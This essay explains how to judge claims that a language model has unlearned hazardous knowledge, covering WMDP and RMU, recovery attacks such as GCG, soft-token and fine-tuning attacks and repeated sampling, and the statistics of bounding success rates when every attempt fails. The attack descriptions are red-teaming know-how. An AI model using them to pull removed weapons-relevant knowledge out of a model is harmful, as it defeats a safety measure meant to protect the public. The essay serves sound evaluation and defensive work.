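# How much confidence failed recovery attempts give that a language model lacks knowledge

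## Removed knowledge, recovery attempts and the limits of testing

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer has specific knowledge. It gained ground as a response to privacy law, which can require a company to delete a person's data even after a model has learned from them. Researchers have since turned to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and to removing knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers who claim to have removed such knowledge usually support the claim by showing that recovery attempts fail. In these attempts, testers question the model, give it unusual prompts, inspect its internal workings or train it further. Testers can make only a finite number of attempts, and an attacker may try something else, so it is hard to say how much confidence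 repeated failures give that the knowledge is gone. Engineers who certify software and veterinarians who declare a herd free of disease face the same kind of question.

### How a model holds knowledge, and how it might lose it

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict how a text will continue, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the predictions fit an enormous body of text, and the model picks up facts in the process. A model that reliably continues "the capital of Norway is" with "Oslo" must contain that fact in some form. The fact is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes, so a developer cannot look it up and delete it, as one could in a database.

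A developer who wants a model without knowledge of some subject can filter documents about it out of the training data, so that the weights never take the knowledge in, except where the filter misses documents or related ones supply it. Unlearning instead alters the weights of a model that already has the knowledge. The training record of a filtered model gives some reason to expect the knowledge to be absent before anyone runs a test, though further training can still add it. There is no such reason with an unlearned model, because it once had the knowledge, and it remains open whether the alteration destroyed that knowledge (removal) or left it in the weights and only kept it from showing in ordinary answers (suppression).

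*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the "gold standard" for judging unlearning as a comparison with a reference model trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. This is usually impractical for large models, because outsiders rarely have the training data and training is too expensive. TOFU, a popular test of unlearning, avoids the problem by using facts about 200 invented authors. Researchers teach a model these facts, try to make it unlearn some of the authors, and can cheaply train a reference model on the rest. When Thaker and colleagues asked such a reference model to name a "forgotten" author from his place and date of birth, it did not refuse, but replied fluently and wrongly that he was renowned for historical fiction. A model that lacks knowledge can therefore give a confident wrong answer, while a refusal suggests that something in the system still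 identifies the topic.

### WMDP and RMU

Much of the work on unlearning dangerous knowledge goes back to 2024, when Li, Pan and colleagues, in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), published an examination together with a method for making a model fail it. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, 1,273 of them on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. It is a proxy because questions about the most dangerous knowledge would themselves help an attacker. The question writers asked instead about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. They also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and a model's scores on those came out close to its scores on the public ones, before unlearning and after. That is some reason to trust the proxy. (An earlier announcement, the Center for AI Safety's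 *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives 4,157 questions and a method called CUT, so figures from the two versions do not mix.)

The method in the revised paper is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes from a text and passes on to the next layer. Li and colleagues choose one fairly early layer, the seventh in a small open model called Zephyr-7B, and draw a random direction u. They then retrain the model to make a two-part penalty small:

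L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The forget part is the average squared distance, over the tokens of hazardous texts, between the layer's activations and the point c·u, where c sets how far that point is from the origin. The retain part is the average squared distance between the new activations and the original ones on ordinary encyclopedia text, and α sets how much this part counts. Training drives the activations on hazardous text towards a large and meaningless value, which later layers have trouble processing, while keeping the activations on other text roughly the same. It changes the weights of only the chosen layer and the two before it.

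Li and colleagues checked the effect on WMDP and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Guessing gives 25% on either.

| Model | WMDP biology, before → after RMU | MMLU, before → after RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

They describe the first two models as near random on the hazardous questions. That is a fair summary, but 31.2% of 1,273 questions is about 397 right answers, and blind guessing would give about 318, with a standard deviation of about 15. Luck does not explain the difference, but leftover knowledge might. So might skill at ruling out implausible options, which requires no knowledge of weapons.

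Newer methods have outperformed RMU on this test, including the one in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which still uses WMDP as its benchmark and RMU as its baseline.

### Three claims about an unlearned model

A developer with the Zephyr result might claim that the model does not answer questions on hazardous biology, that no attack anyone tried made it answer, or that the knowledge is absent from the weights. These claims are listed from weakest to strongest, and each stronger claim needs evidence that the weaker ones do not supply.

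A model can fail to answer a question and still have all its knowledge. Thaker and colleagues showed this on TOFU with a simple filter that searches each question and answer for the names of the authors to be forgotten and replaces any matching answer with an apology. Without changing any of the model's weights, the filter withheld every answer it should have when 1% or 5% of the authors were to be forgotten, and 99.7% of them at 10%, and it left the remaining answers correct. A system that does well on a test can also fail on slightly different questions. ECO, a published method that trains a classifier to spot forbidden questions and scrambles them before they reach the model, scored well on TOFU. But when Thaker and colleagues put a forbidden question and a permitted one in the same prompt, the system answered both correctly.

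Deliberate attacks recover more of the removed information. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), RMU and three other methods all showed some forgetting on TOFU under the usual measures, but adversarial prompts still drew out the target information in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases on average, compared with 87.5% for a model that had undergone no unlearning. Another language model judged the leaks, so the exact rates may be off, but the gap between treated and untreated models is small. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, for RMU and four other methods, questions requiring several linked facts usually recovered more than questions about a single fact. A test of simple questions is therefore likely to overstate how much a method has removed.

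Li and colleagues tried two ways of recovering knowledge from a model unlearned with RMU, and both largely failed. First, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from the model's activations, on half of the WMDP questions. On the other half, the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also ran GCG, an automatic search for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to the end of a question. GCG got past the original Yi-34B's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. Li and colleagues concluded that probes and adversarial attacks cannot recover the unlearned knowledge, though their evidence for GCG came from only two prompts, one from biology and one from computer security.

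Li and colleagues report a counterexample in an appendix to the same paper. They applied unlearning to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr derives, then trained it further on the computer-security texts that had served as the forget set. Its WMDP score in computer security recovered. This experiment used the first release of the questions and the method. They write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates" knowledge more than it unlearns it, since it changes only three layers. They also note that this kind of recovery is outside their threat model, because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning last, just before deployment. This is a reasonable defence of the method for that use, but it does not support the claim that the knowledge is absent.

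Even so, the appendix result does not prove retention, because the texts used for the further training cover the subject of the test and may have taught some of it afresh. A second experiment by Thaker and colleagues also suggests suppression. They took harmless exam questions and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the hazardous texts, leaving the correct answer in place. On college biology, the original Zephyr's score fell by 2% and the RMU version's by 20%. The RMU model had the knowledge to answer the questions it newly missed, since it had answered them before the swap, but a single inserted term was enough to stop it. A low score under RMU can therefore come from disruption as well as from ignorance.

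*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks such cases from behavioural suppression, through partial weakening of the internal representations, to true forgetting, which it equates with a defence that holds against every class of attacker. The ranking is useful, but no finite set of trials can show that a defence holds against every attacker.

### What a failed attempt can mean

If a recovery attempt gets a model to produce a fact it supposedly lacks, the model already had that fact, unless it guessed correctly (a one-in-four chance on WMDP) or the attempt itself supplied the information, as further training can.

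A failed attempt is much less conclusive than a successful one because it has several possible explanations. The knowledge may be absent. It may be present but out of reach of that kind of attack, as perhaps happened when GCG failed to recover knowledge that later training brought back. The attack may be the right one but need more time or computing power; 2,500 steps is a lot for a research paper, but a state could run far more. The test may also miss knowledge that remains. An unlearned model may fail to complete sentences but still pick the right answer from a list, so a tester who only asks for completions will record a failure. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers drew out of a model and what someone could draw out of it, and a failed attempt alone gives no information about the size of that gap.

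Programmers know this asymmetry from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." It appears in the section "On the reliability of mechanisms" of his *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but trying all 2^54 possible ones would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but its users need every one to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. Someone who vouches for an unlearned model is in much the same position, with the added difficulty that an attacker chooses the inputs deliberately.

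Dijkstra's remark has limits. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by trying them all. The 1,273 biology questions are such a set, so a tester who has run them all knows for certain how the model does on those questions in that format. But nobody can try every possible prompt, attack method and training run. Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and to argue from its structure. That approach is mostly unavailable for language models for now, because nobody can tell from the weights that a fact is missing, and a probe that looks inside the model is another test that may miss a fact the model has.

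Failed recovery attempts therefore cannot prove that a model lacks the knowledge, but they provide some evidence, and a hundred varied attempts by skilled people surely provide more than a single careless one. How much confidence do such failures justify?

### Probability, likelihood and confidence

Stating how much confidence failed recovery attempts give requires three terms that people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. One is probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how often something happens in the long run or, on another reading, how strongly a person should expect it. If an attack extracts the knowledge from a model one time in ten, its probability of success on a single try is 0.1.

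A likelihood is the probability of the observed results if a given hypothesis is true. Suppose the attack just described fails ten times. If the knowledge is absent, ten failures were certain, so the likelihood is 1. If the knowledge is present and the tries are independent, the likelihood is about 0.35. The evidence favours absence by a factor of about three, which is too weak to rely on. After fifty failures, the likelihood if the knowledge is present drops to about 0.005, which makes the case for absence much stronger. But if the attack could never reach knowledge suppressed in this particular way, any number of failures is certain whether the knowledge is present or absent, and the failures favour neither hypothesis. So we can't interpret the number of failures without knowing how likely the attack would be to succeed if the knowledge were present.

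A confidence level describes how often a procedure gives true statements. Suppose auditors examine many models and always use the same rule to turn their test results into a statement such as "fewer than one attempt in fifty of this kind would succeed". The rule has a confidence level of 95% if it leads to a false statement in at most 5% of audits, whatever the true success rates are. This does not make any one statement 95% probable, nor does it mean there is a 95% probability that the knowledge is absent. An auditor who examined only models that had kept the knowledge could still be right in 95% of her statements about success rates.

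## When knowledge counts as recovered

Suppose a tester asks an unlearned model the same open question fifty times and gets the right answer once. She can report a success because the model produced the fact, or a failure because 2% is below the 10% she had in mind. A count of failed attempts is therefore meaningful only once the tester has defined success. She has to decide what score a model without the knowledge would get, whether she cares about single facts or a whole test, how many tries to allow, and in what format the model must answer.

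### What ignorance scores

The simplest rule counts knowledge as recovered once accuracy rises above chance, which is 25% on a four-option test such as WMDP. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that chance is a poor baseline for the biology questions, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right. A model can learn such habits from ordinary exams, so a score of 40% need not mean that it knows anything about pathogens.

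O'Brien and colleagues built two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they showed three other language models the options without the question and removed the questions whose answers these models could guess, which left 868. For the second, called "cloze", they removed the list of options. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer's text after the question, adjusted for length, and took the most probable answer as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make no sense without the list, such as questions with the option "all of the above". Chance is still 25%, but the model can no longer compare the options with one another.

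The 46% figure also changes how to read a low score. A model that lacks knowledge of the subject but has some test-taking skill should score above 25% on the original questions, so one that scores exactly 25% after unlearning can probably no longer use that skill either. Comparing it with a reference model that never learned the subject avoids this problem, because the reference model's score shows what to expect on that test from a model without the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on data filtered to remove texts about dangerous biology. These models scored at chance on the cloze questions. The developer of a much larger model would need to train its own reference model, which would cost far more.

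A model's score also depends on how its answers are read. Li and colleagues compared the scores that a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, so every model answers every question. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a version of the same test in a public collection of AI evaluations, instead asks the model to write a line with its chosen letter. A model that responds with gibberish would presumably score far below the 25% expected from guessing, but this would show only that its answers were unreadable, not that it lacked the knowledge.

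### A model that knows thirty answers

Suppose an ignorant model scores 25%, or about 318 of the 1,273 biology questions. A model needs about 345 right answers, or 27%, to score above chance at the usual one-sided 95% level.

A model that knows 30 of the answers and guesses the other 1,243 would get about 341 right on average (30 + 1,243/4), or 26.8%. That is below the significance threshold, so a tester who treats "not significantly above chance" as "ignorant" would conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. Scores vary with luck, but about six in ten such models would be judged ignorant. A model has to know about fifty answers before the test detects its knowledge four times out of five.

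A significance test assumes that the model is ignorant and rejects that assumption only if the results strongly contradict it. A weak test rarely produces such results. With only 100 questions, a model that knew eight of the answers would usually pass as ignorant, though it knows more than three times as large a share of the material as the model with thirty answers. Under this rule, a developer can make a model look more ignorant by asking it fewer questions.

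Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model lacks knowledge. The tester first sets a margin, the largest excess over the baseline that she will treat as no knowledge. The null hypothesis is that the model exceeds this margin. She declares the model equivalent to an ignorant one only if a model at the margin would score as low as the tested model less than 5% of the time. Asking fewer questions makes this test harder to pass. The calculation below uses 1,273 questions and a 25% baseline.

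| Margin above chance | Known answers that would produce it | Highest score that passes | Share of pure guessers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 34 | 24.9% | 48% |
| 3 points | 51 | 25.8% | 77% |
| 4 points | 68 | 26.9% | 94% |

The model that knows thirty answers usually fails at a margin of two or three points and passes slightly more often than not at four. Passing at four points is correct, because a pass supports only the claim that the model knows fewer than about 68 answers, which is true. At two points, about half of all models that know none of the answers also fail, and the remedy is to write more questions. Choosing the margin is not a statistical question, because it depends on how much harm someone could do with the number of answers the margin allows.

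The full procedure also sets a margin below the baseline, because a model that scores 15% by choosing answer letters is probably avoiding the right answers, which requires recognising them. If the baseline is a reference model's score, both scores have sampling error, so testing for the same margin takes more questions.

By the same arithmetic, Zephyr's score of 31.2% after RMU would correspond to about 105 known answers if exam skill did not contribute to it.

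### One fact or the whole test

An average score doesn't show which answers a model knows. A model that knows thirty scattered pieces of trivia about viruses is less worrying than one that knows thirty facts that together describe one procedure, yet both score 26.8%. A tester who cares about individual facts can ask each question five times, with the options in a different order each time. A model that guesses gets all five right on about one question in a thousand, so the tester would expect about one such question in the whole test, and thirty known answers would stand out. But questions that a model gets right by using the length of the options would stand out too, because shuffling doesn't change the length.

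A lucky guess is much less likely in free text, so one correct answer counts for more, but someone must decide whether the text contains the answer. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to do so: count the words that the reply shares with the correct answer, measure how close the two are in meaning, use a separate model to decide whether the reply implies the answer, or ask a language model to act as judge. The paper's judge gives a yes or no for TOFU's simple facts, but a grade from 1 to 3 for WMDP, where a reply can reveal part of the answer. With a graded scale, researchers must also choose which grades count as success.

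### One correct answer in many samples

Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so each question has a single fixed reply. Deployed chatbots usually draw the next token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. If unlearning has moved the right token from most probable to second, a greedy test will never show it, but a user who asks repeatedly will eventually see it. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the answer's first token is the main obstacle, and once the model draws it, the rest of the forgotten answer follows with high confidence.

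Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing reply among k:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

Each S is the score of one reply, from 0 to 1. If each reply is either right or wrong, and right with probability p, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that gives the answer in 1% of its replies therefore has a leak@64 of 47% and a leak@128 of 72%. The average score per reply stays at 1% however often the attacker asks, so Reisizadeh and colleagues criticise an earlier evaluation that used this average to measure leakage.

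To estimate the measure, they draw n replies, with n larger than k, and count the c replies that leak. The estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the probability that k replies picked at random from the n include at least one leak. With two leaks in 200 replies, the estimate for k = 64 is 54%. Checking a single batch of 64 replies for a leak has the same expected value, but the result for any one question can only be 0 or 1, so it is much noisier.

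On TOFU, WMDP and MUSE-News, a test built from news articles, leakage rose sharply with k for almost every existing method. The methods ranked mostly as they had under greedy decoding, so the greedy test is a fair guide to which method is better, but it is a poor guide to how much a model still reveals. Reisizadeh and colleagues also fit a curve to the increase, L_k = 1 − (1 − L₁)k^(−γ), where L₁ is the leakage in one reply and γ describes how quickly leakage grows with k. Their own method, which searches for leaking replies during unlearning and trains against them, brought leakage on TOFU close to zero even at 128 replies.

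A rule of one success in k tries has a weakness that appears in their own examples. One question asks which number will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. Three unlearned models produced irrelevant text under greedy decoding, but each gave 669 in at least one of 64 replies. The reference model, which was retrained without the relevant articles, also gave 669 in at least one of 64. It may have guessed, since 669 is close to 666. The reference model therefore fails the one-in-64 rule along with the others, so a tester has to give it the same number of tries and compare the results.

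The rule fails for multiple-choice questions, because someone who guesses sixteen times on the same question gets it right at least once 99% of the time. The best measure also depends on whether the attacker can recognise a correct reply. An attacker who can needs to receive it only once, but one who receives 64 different laboratory temperatures and cannot tell which is correct has learned little, so the rate of correct replies is the better measure in that case.

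### Answers that the attack supplies

An attack can also produce an answer that the model never had. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. A model converts every token into a long list of numbers before processing it. An attacker who has the weights can adjust such numbers directly, without using words, until the model produces a desired text. These artificial inputs are called soft tokens. Chen and colleagues needed about three soft tokens on average to draw out the supposedly forgotten TOFU answers, and about as many for models that had never seen TOFU.

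They then tried strings of random characters, which no model could have memorised. One soft token was enough to produce 150 random characters, and ten produced more than 400. A single token can do this because it consists of 4,096 adjustable numbers in the two Llama models they attacked, while 150 characters drawn at random from 94 symbols contain only about 980 bits. The attacker must also know the target text in advance to adjust the numbers towards it. Such an attack can succeed against any model, so its success is no evidence of what the model knows.

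They repeat the mistake with the thirty answers when they compare the number of soft tokens needed for trained, untrained and unlearned models. They found no significant difference (the smallest p-value on TOFU was 0.509) and treated the models as indistinguishable. But the standard deviations were as large as the averages and they set no margin for equivalence, so these tests cannot show that the numbers are equal and are weaker evidence than the random strings.

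Ordinary text prompts carry less information, but possibly still enough to supply answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined Enhanced GCG, a version of the GCG attack that puts the same 100-token string before every question. Earlier researchers had used it to raise an unlearned model's score on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. Naming one of four options takes two bits, so supplying 55% of about 1,300 answers takes roughly 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so it could in principle contain those answers.

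That calculation shows only that the string has room for the answers. The earlier researchers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it is unclear how the search could have put the answers to the other questions into it. Feng and colleagues' experiment is more informative. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, used seven questions to search for a string on that model, and then gave the string to the original Llama, which had been through neither the training nor the search. Its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried over some of the answers, or it may have brought out exam skill or knowledge that the original model already had. Either way, the original model had not undergone unlearning, so a similar gain in an unlearned model doesn't prove that the attack reversed the unlearning.

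The format of the answer made an even larger difference. With Enhanced GCG, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues read off its preferred letter, but 26.3% when they checked the text of its answers. They conclude that the attack may make the model seem to know more than it does by improving only its multiple-choice performance. Their description leaves unclear whether the text scoring still chose among the four listed answers or graded free text. In the first case, 26.3% is about chance. In the second, it would indicate substantial knowledge, because a model without that knowledge would score close to zero.

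O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar split in models with filtered training data. They altered the models' activations, tuning the changes on 32 questions that they kept out of the test. This raised scores on multiple choice but not on the cloze version, and they suspect that the model learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. An attack can therefore teach the format of a test even when separate tuning questions prevent it from teaching specific answers.

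### Training on some facts and testing on others

Further training is a powerful way to recover a model's knowledge, but it is also the method most likely to teach the model something it lacked. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a way to distinguish recovery from teaching in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), starting from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If an unlearning method has truly removed the date, the weights should not differ in any predictable way between the real and imagined histories. This condition is written I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work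 out from other knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They take independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. They then train the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Knowing when a treaty was signed does not help with the date of an earthquake, so the training should not be able to teach the test answers. If the model recovers them, they must have been in the weights. The attack works when one mechanism hides all the facts, because undoing it for some of them undoes it for the rest.

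In their main experiments, Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent to make the model get the facts wrong while keeping its other abilities, and training on incorrect answers. After unlearning, they trained the models further on 628 questions and tested them on 157 others. With every method, accuracy on facts learned in the original training reached at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same further training. So most of the knowledge was still in the models, at least for the methods and models of 2024.

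The 88% includes correct guesses, because Deeb and Roger did not subtract chance. If the original model scored 75%, a model that was only guessing and scored 25% would show 33% recovery. Deeb and Roger also tested birthdays of invented people, which they had taught the model shortly before unlearning. Recovery was under 35% for two of the methods, which may mean almost complete removal, but it remained high for RMU. They warn that tests on freshly taught facts can make a method look more robust than it would be on ordinary knowledge. The same caution applies to TOFU, whose facts researchers also teach shortly before removing them.

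They checked whether the birthdays were independent by running the attack on a Llama model that had never learned any of them. Its best score across several learning rates and training lengths was 31.2%, somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing. Choosing the maximum raises the reported score even when the model has no knowledge to recover, so the score of an unlearned model attacked in the same way should be compared with 31.2%, not 25%.

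Feng and colleagues showed that training and test questions can fail to be independent even when they concern unrelated subjects. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each author, and trained Phi-1.5 on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, though the authors are unrelated and the model, released before TOFU existed, could not have known about any of them. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can learn. Deeb and Roger also trained and tested in multiple-choice format, so part of the recovery on their WMDP questions could come from improved skill at answering such questions. That explanation is less convincing for their questions about the years of historical events, where recovery was also high. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released in 2025 allow a direct test of how much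 the training itself raises accuracy, since they lack much of the material and are available for anyone to train in the same way.

The opposite error, missing knowledge the model still has, also occurs. Feng and colleagues recount an experiment in which training an RMU model on just five examples from outside the removed material raised its score on WMDP biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples can hardly teach about 400 answers, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the model. Deeb and Roger's attack can also miss knowledge. It worked when they deliberately hid some birthdays and left others intact, raising accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. But they expect it to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network. The attack also cannot test skills such as programming, because learning one part of a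 skill helps with the rest.

### Fixing the rule before the results

The same data can support opposite conclusions depending on what counts as recovery, so a developer who chooses the rule after seeing the results can choose one that favors their claim. Feng and colleagues compared the original Zephyr with versions unlearned by RMU and by another method, NPO. They searched for the shortest addition to each question that produced the right answer, and counted a success if it was short enough. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, unlearning barely lowered the success rate. When the right letter had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary, both methods lowered the rate sharply. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the rate on biology and computer security, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

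Repeated attempts create a milder form of the same problem. A tester who runs twenty independent attacks on a model that lacks the knowledge, each with a 5% chance of a false success, will see at least one false success about 64% of the time. If she can dismiss that result as a fluke afterward, she can dismiss a real success the same way. She can avoid this by fixing the questions, scoring, number of tries, baseline, margin and test version before the first attack, and by running every attack on a reference model too. The version matters because the questions can change. According to a copy of the WMDP project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, its maintainers removed some biology questions in April 2024 because they had too little potential for misuse.

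Feng and colleagues also recommend an "injection budget", a declared limit on how much information an attack may add to the model. This limit helps when the tester wants to know whether a successful attack recovered knowledge the model already had. When an attack fails, however, the failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge if the attack could have taught it the answers. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on a collection that includes the source papers for WMDP's biology questions, and the models still resisted the attack.

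## Confidence bounds when every attempt fails

Suppose a tester has decided what counts as recovery and made n attempts on an unlearned model, all of which failed. The success rate of such attempts may be zero, or it may be too low for n attempts to reveal. The tester cannot tell these cases apart, but can work out which success rates are too high to fit the result.

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, three hundred attempts all fail about 5% of the time, and if p is 2%, only about 0.2% of the time. The tester chooses how improbable such a clean run must be before she rejects the rate behind it, usually 5%, and solves for the rate that gives exactly that probability:

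(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any success rate above p_upper makes a run with no successes even less probable, so p_upper is a 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate. This limit is called the zero-failure bound, where "failure" means a failure of the system under test. For an unlearned model, a failure is a successful recovery. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the general method, which covers any number of successes, in 1934.

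For more than about 30 attempts, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

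| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit | Rule of three | 99% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 7.4% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.00015% |

With very few attempts, the upper limit is too high to exclude much. Li and colleagues' two failed GCG attacks, for example, exclude only success rates above 78%. Some software splits the 5% between the two ends of the interval, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 attempts.

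### Reading the limit

The upper limit is not an estimate of the success rate, which could be much lower. If the true rate were half the limit, the same number of attempts would still all fail 22% of the time, and at a tenth of the limit they would all fail 74% of the time. The limit also depends on the number of attempts. If two developers tested identical models and every attempt failed, one who made 60 attempts would report a limit of 4.9%, and one who made 3,000 would report 0.1%.

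Drug regulation shows the problem with treating an upper bound as an estimate. Regulators' guidance tells companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to a side effect that appeared only after the drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can put a side effect in too high a frequency class simply because the trials were small.

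The limit also applies only to the attack distribution, the population of attempts from which the tested attempts are supposed to be a random sample. If the tester sampled only rephrased questions, p is the success rate of rephrased questions, and the limit does not extend to fine-tuning.

### From one attempt to a campaign

A limit of 0.1% per attempt sounds reassuring until someone makes a thousand attempts. An attacker's N independent attempts, like the repeated replies behind leak@k, include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Putting the auditor's upper limit in place of p gives the campaign form of the bound:

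chance of at least one success ≤ 1 − 0.05^(N/n)

The upper limit on the attacker's chance of at least one success depends only on the ratio of the attacker's N attempts to the auditor's n. If the attacker tries as often as the auditor did, the limit is 95%, however large the audit was, because the auditor's upper limit on the success rate per attempt is the rate at which n attempts have a 5% chance of all failing. Keeping the attacker's chance to at most 1% takes about 298 audit attempts for every attempt by the attacker, so an attacker with 10,000 tries requires an audit of about 3 million.

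Many engineers would prefer a direct probability that the next N attempts will all fail. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives one with Bayesian statistics, by updating an observer's prior beliefs about the failure rate with the test results. If the observer starts with no opinion, a program that has run without failure for a time t₀ has probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of running without failure for a further time t. The observer therefore gives any failure-free run an even chance of being followed by another of the same length. The table compares this probability with the campaign bound after an audit of 3,000 failed attempts.

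| Attacker's attempts | 95% limit on chance of success | Bayesian probability of success, no prior opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 95% | 50% |
| 300 | 26% | 9% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The two columns address different questions, but in both, the attacker's prospects depend on how N compares with n. Both also assume that the attacker only repeats the kind of attempt the auditor made.

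The upper limit is cautious in this calculation because a high p favours the attacker, but in other calculations it is too optimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative upper 95% bounds may backfire when they are used in further predictions or decisions. Suppose an auditor with 300 failures plans a second audit and takes the upper bound of 1% as the success rate. She concludes that another 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance is only 26%, so her planned audit is far too small.

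### Attempts that resemble one another

The formula multiplies the failure probabilities together, which is correct only if one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Recovery attempts rarely meet this condition. Testers reword a few prompt templates or run one attack from many random starting points, and whatever makes one of these attempts fail tends to make the others fail too.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a correction from survey sampling to red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. The correction divides the number of attempts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to get the effective number of independent attempts. Here m is the number of attempts in each family, and ρ is the correlation within a family, which is 0 if its members are no more alike than other attempts and 1 if they all succeed or all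 fail together.

If 1,000 attempts fall into ten families of 100, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 within each family, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 and the effective number of attempts is about 20. If all the attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 14%. Treating the 1,000 attempts as independent would give 0.3%.

Kaur warns that putting the effective number into the exact formula is only a heuristic, because the design effect describes how much an average varies, not how often a count comes out at zero. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own success rate, drawn from a flexible distribution between 0 and 1. For the ten families this gives a limit of about 6%, but a different distribution with the same correlation gives a different answer. If about a quarter of all possible families succeeded on 57% of attempts and the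 rest never did, ten random families would include none of the successful ones 5% of the time, and the average success rate would be about 15%. The correlation alone therefore does not determine the limit, though even 6% is about twenty times the naive figure.

A tester also cannot estimate ρ from a run with no successes. She has to measure it on a model that some of the attacks do beat, assume a value, or avoid the problem by counting families instead of attempts. If ten randomly chosen families of 100 attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another such family produces at least one success is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, whatever ρ is. Kaur counts adaptive attacks in the same way. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and a second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried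 over.

Varying the attempts therefore lowers the limit more than adding similar ones. If the tester spreads the same 1,000 attempts over a hundred families of ten, with ρ still at 0.5, the limit falls to 1.6% by the design effect and 1.0% by the beta-binomial model.

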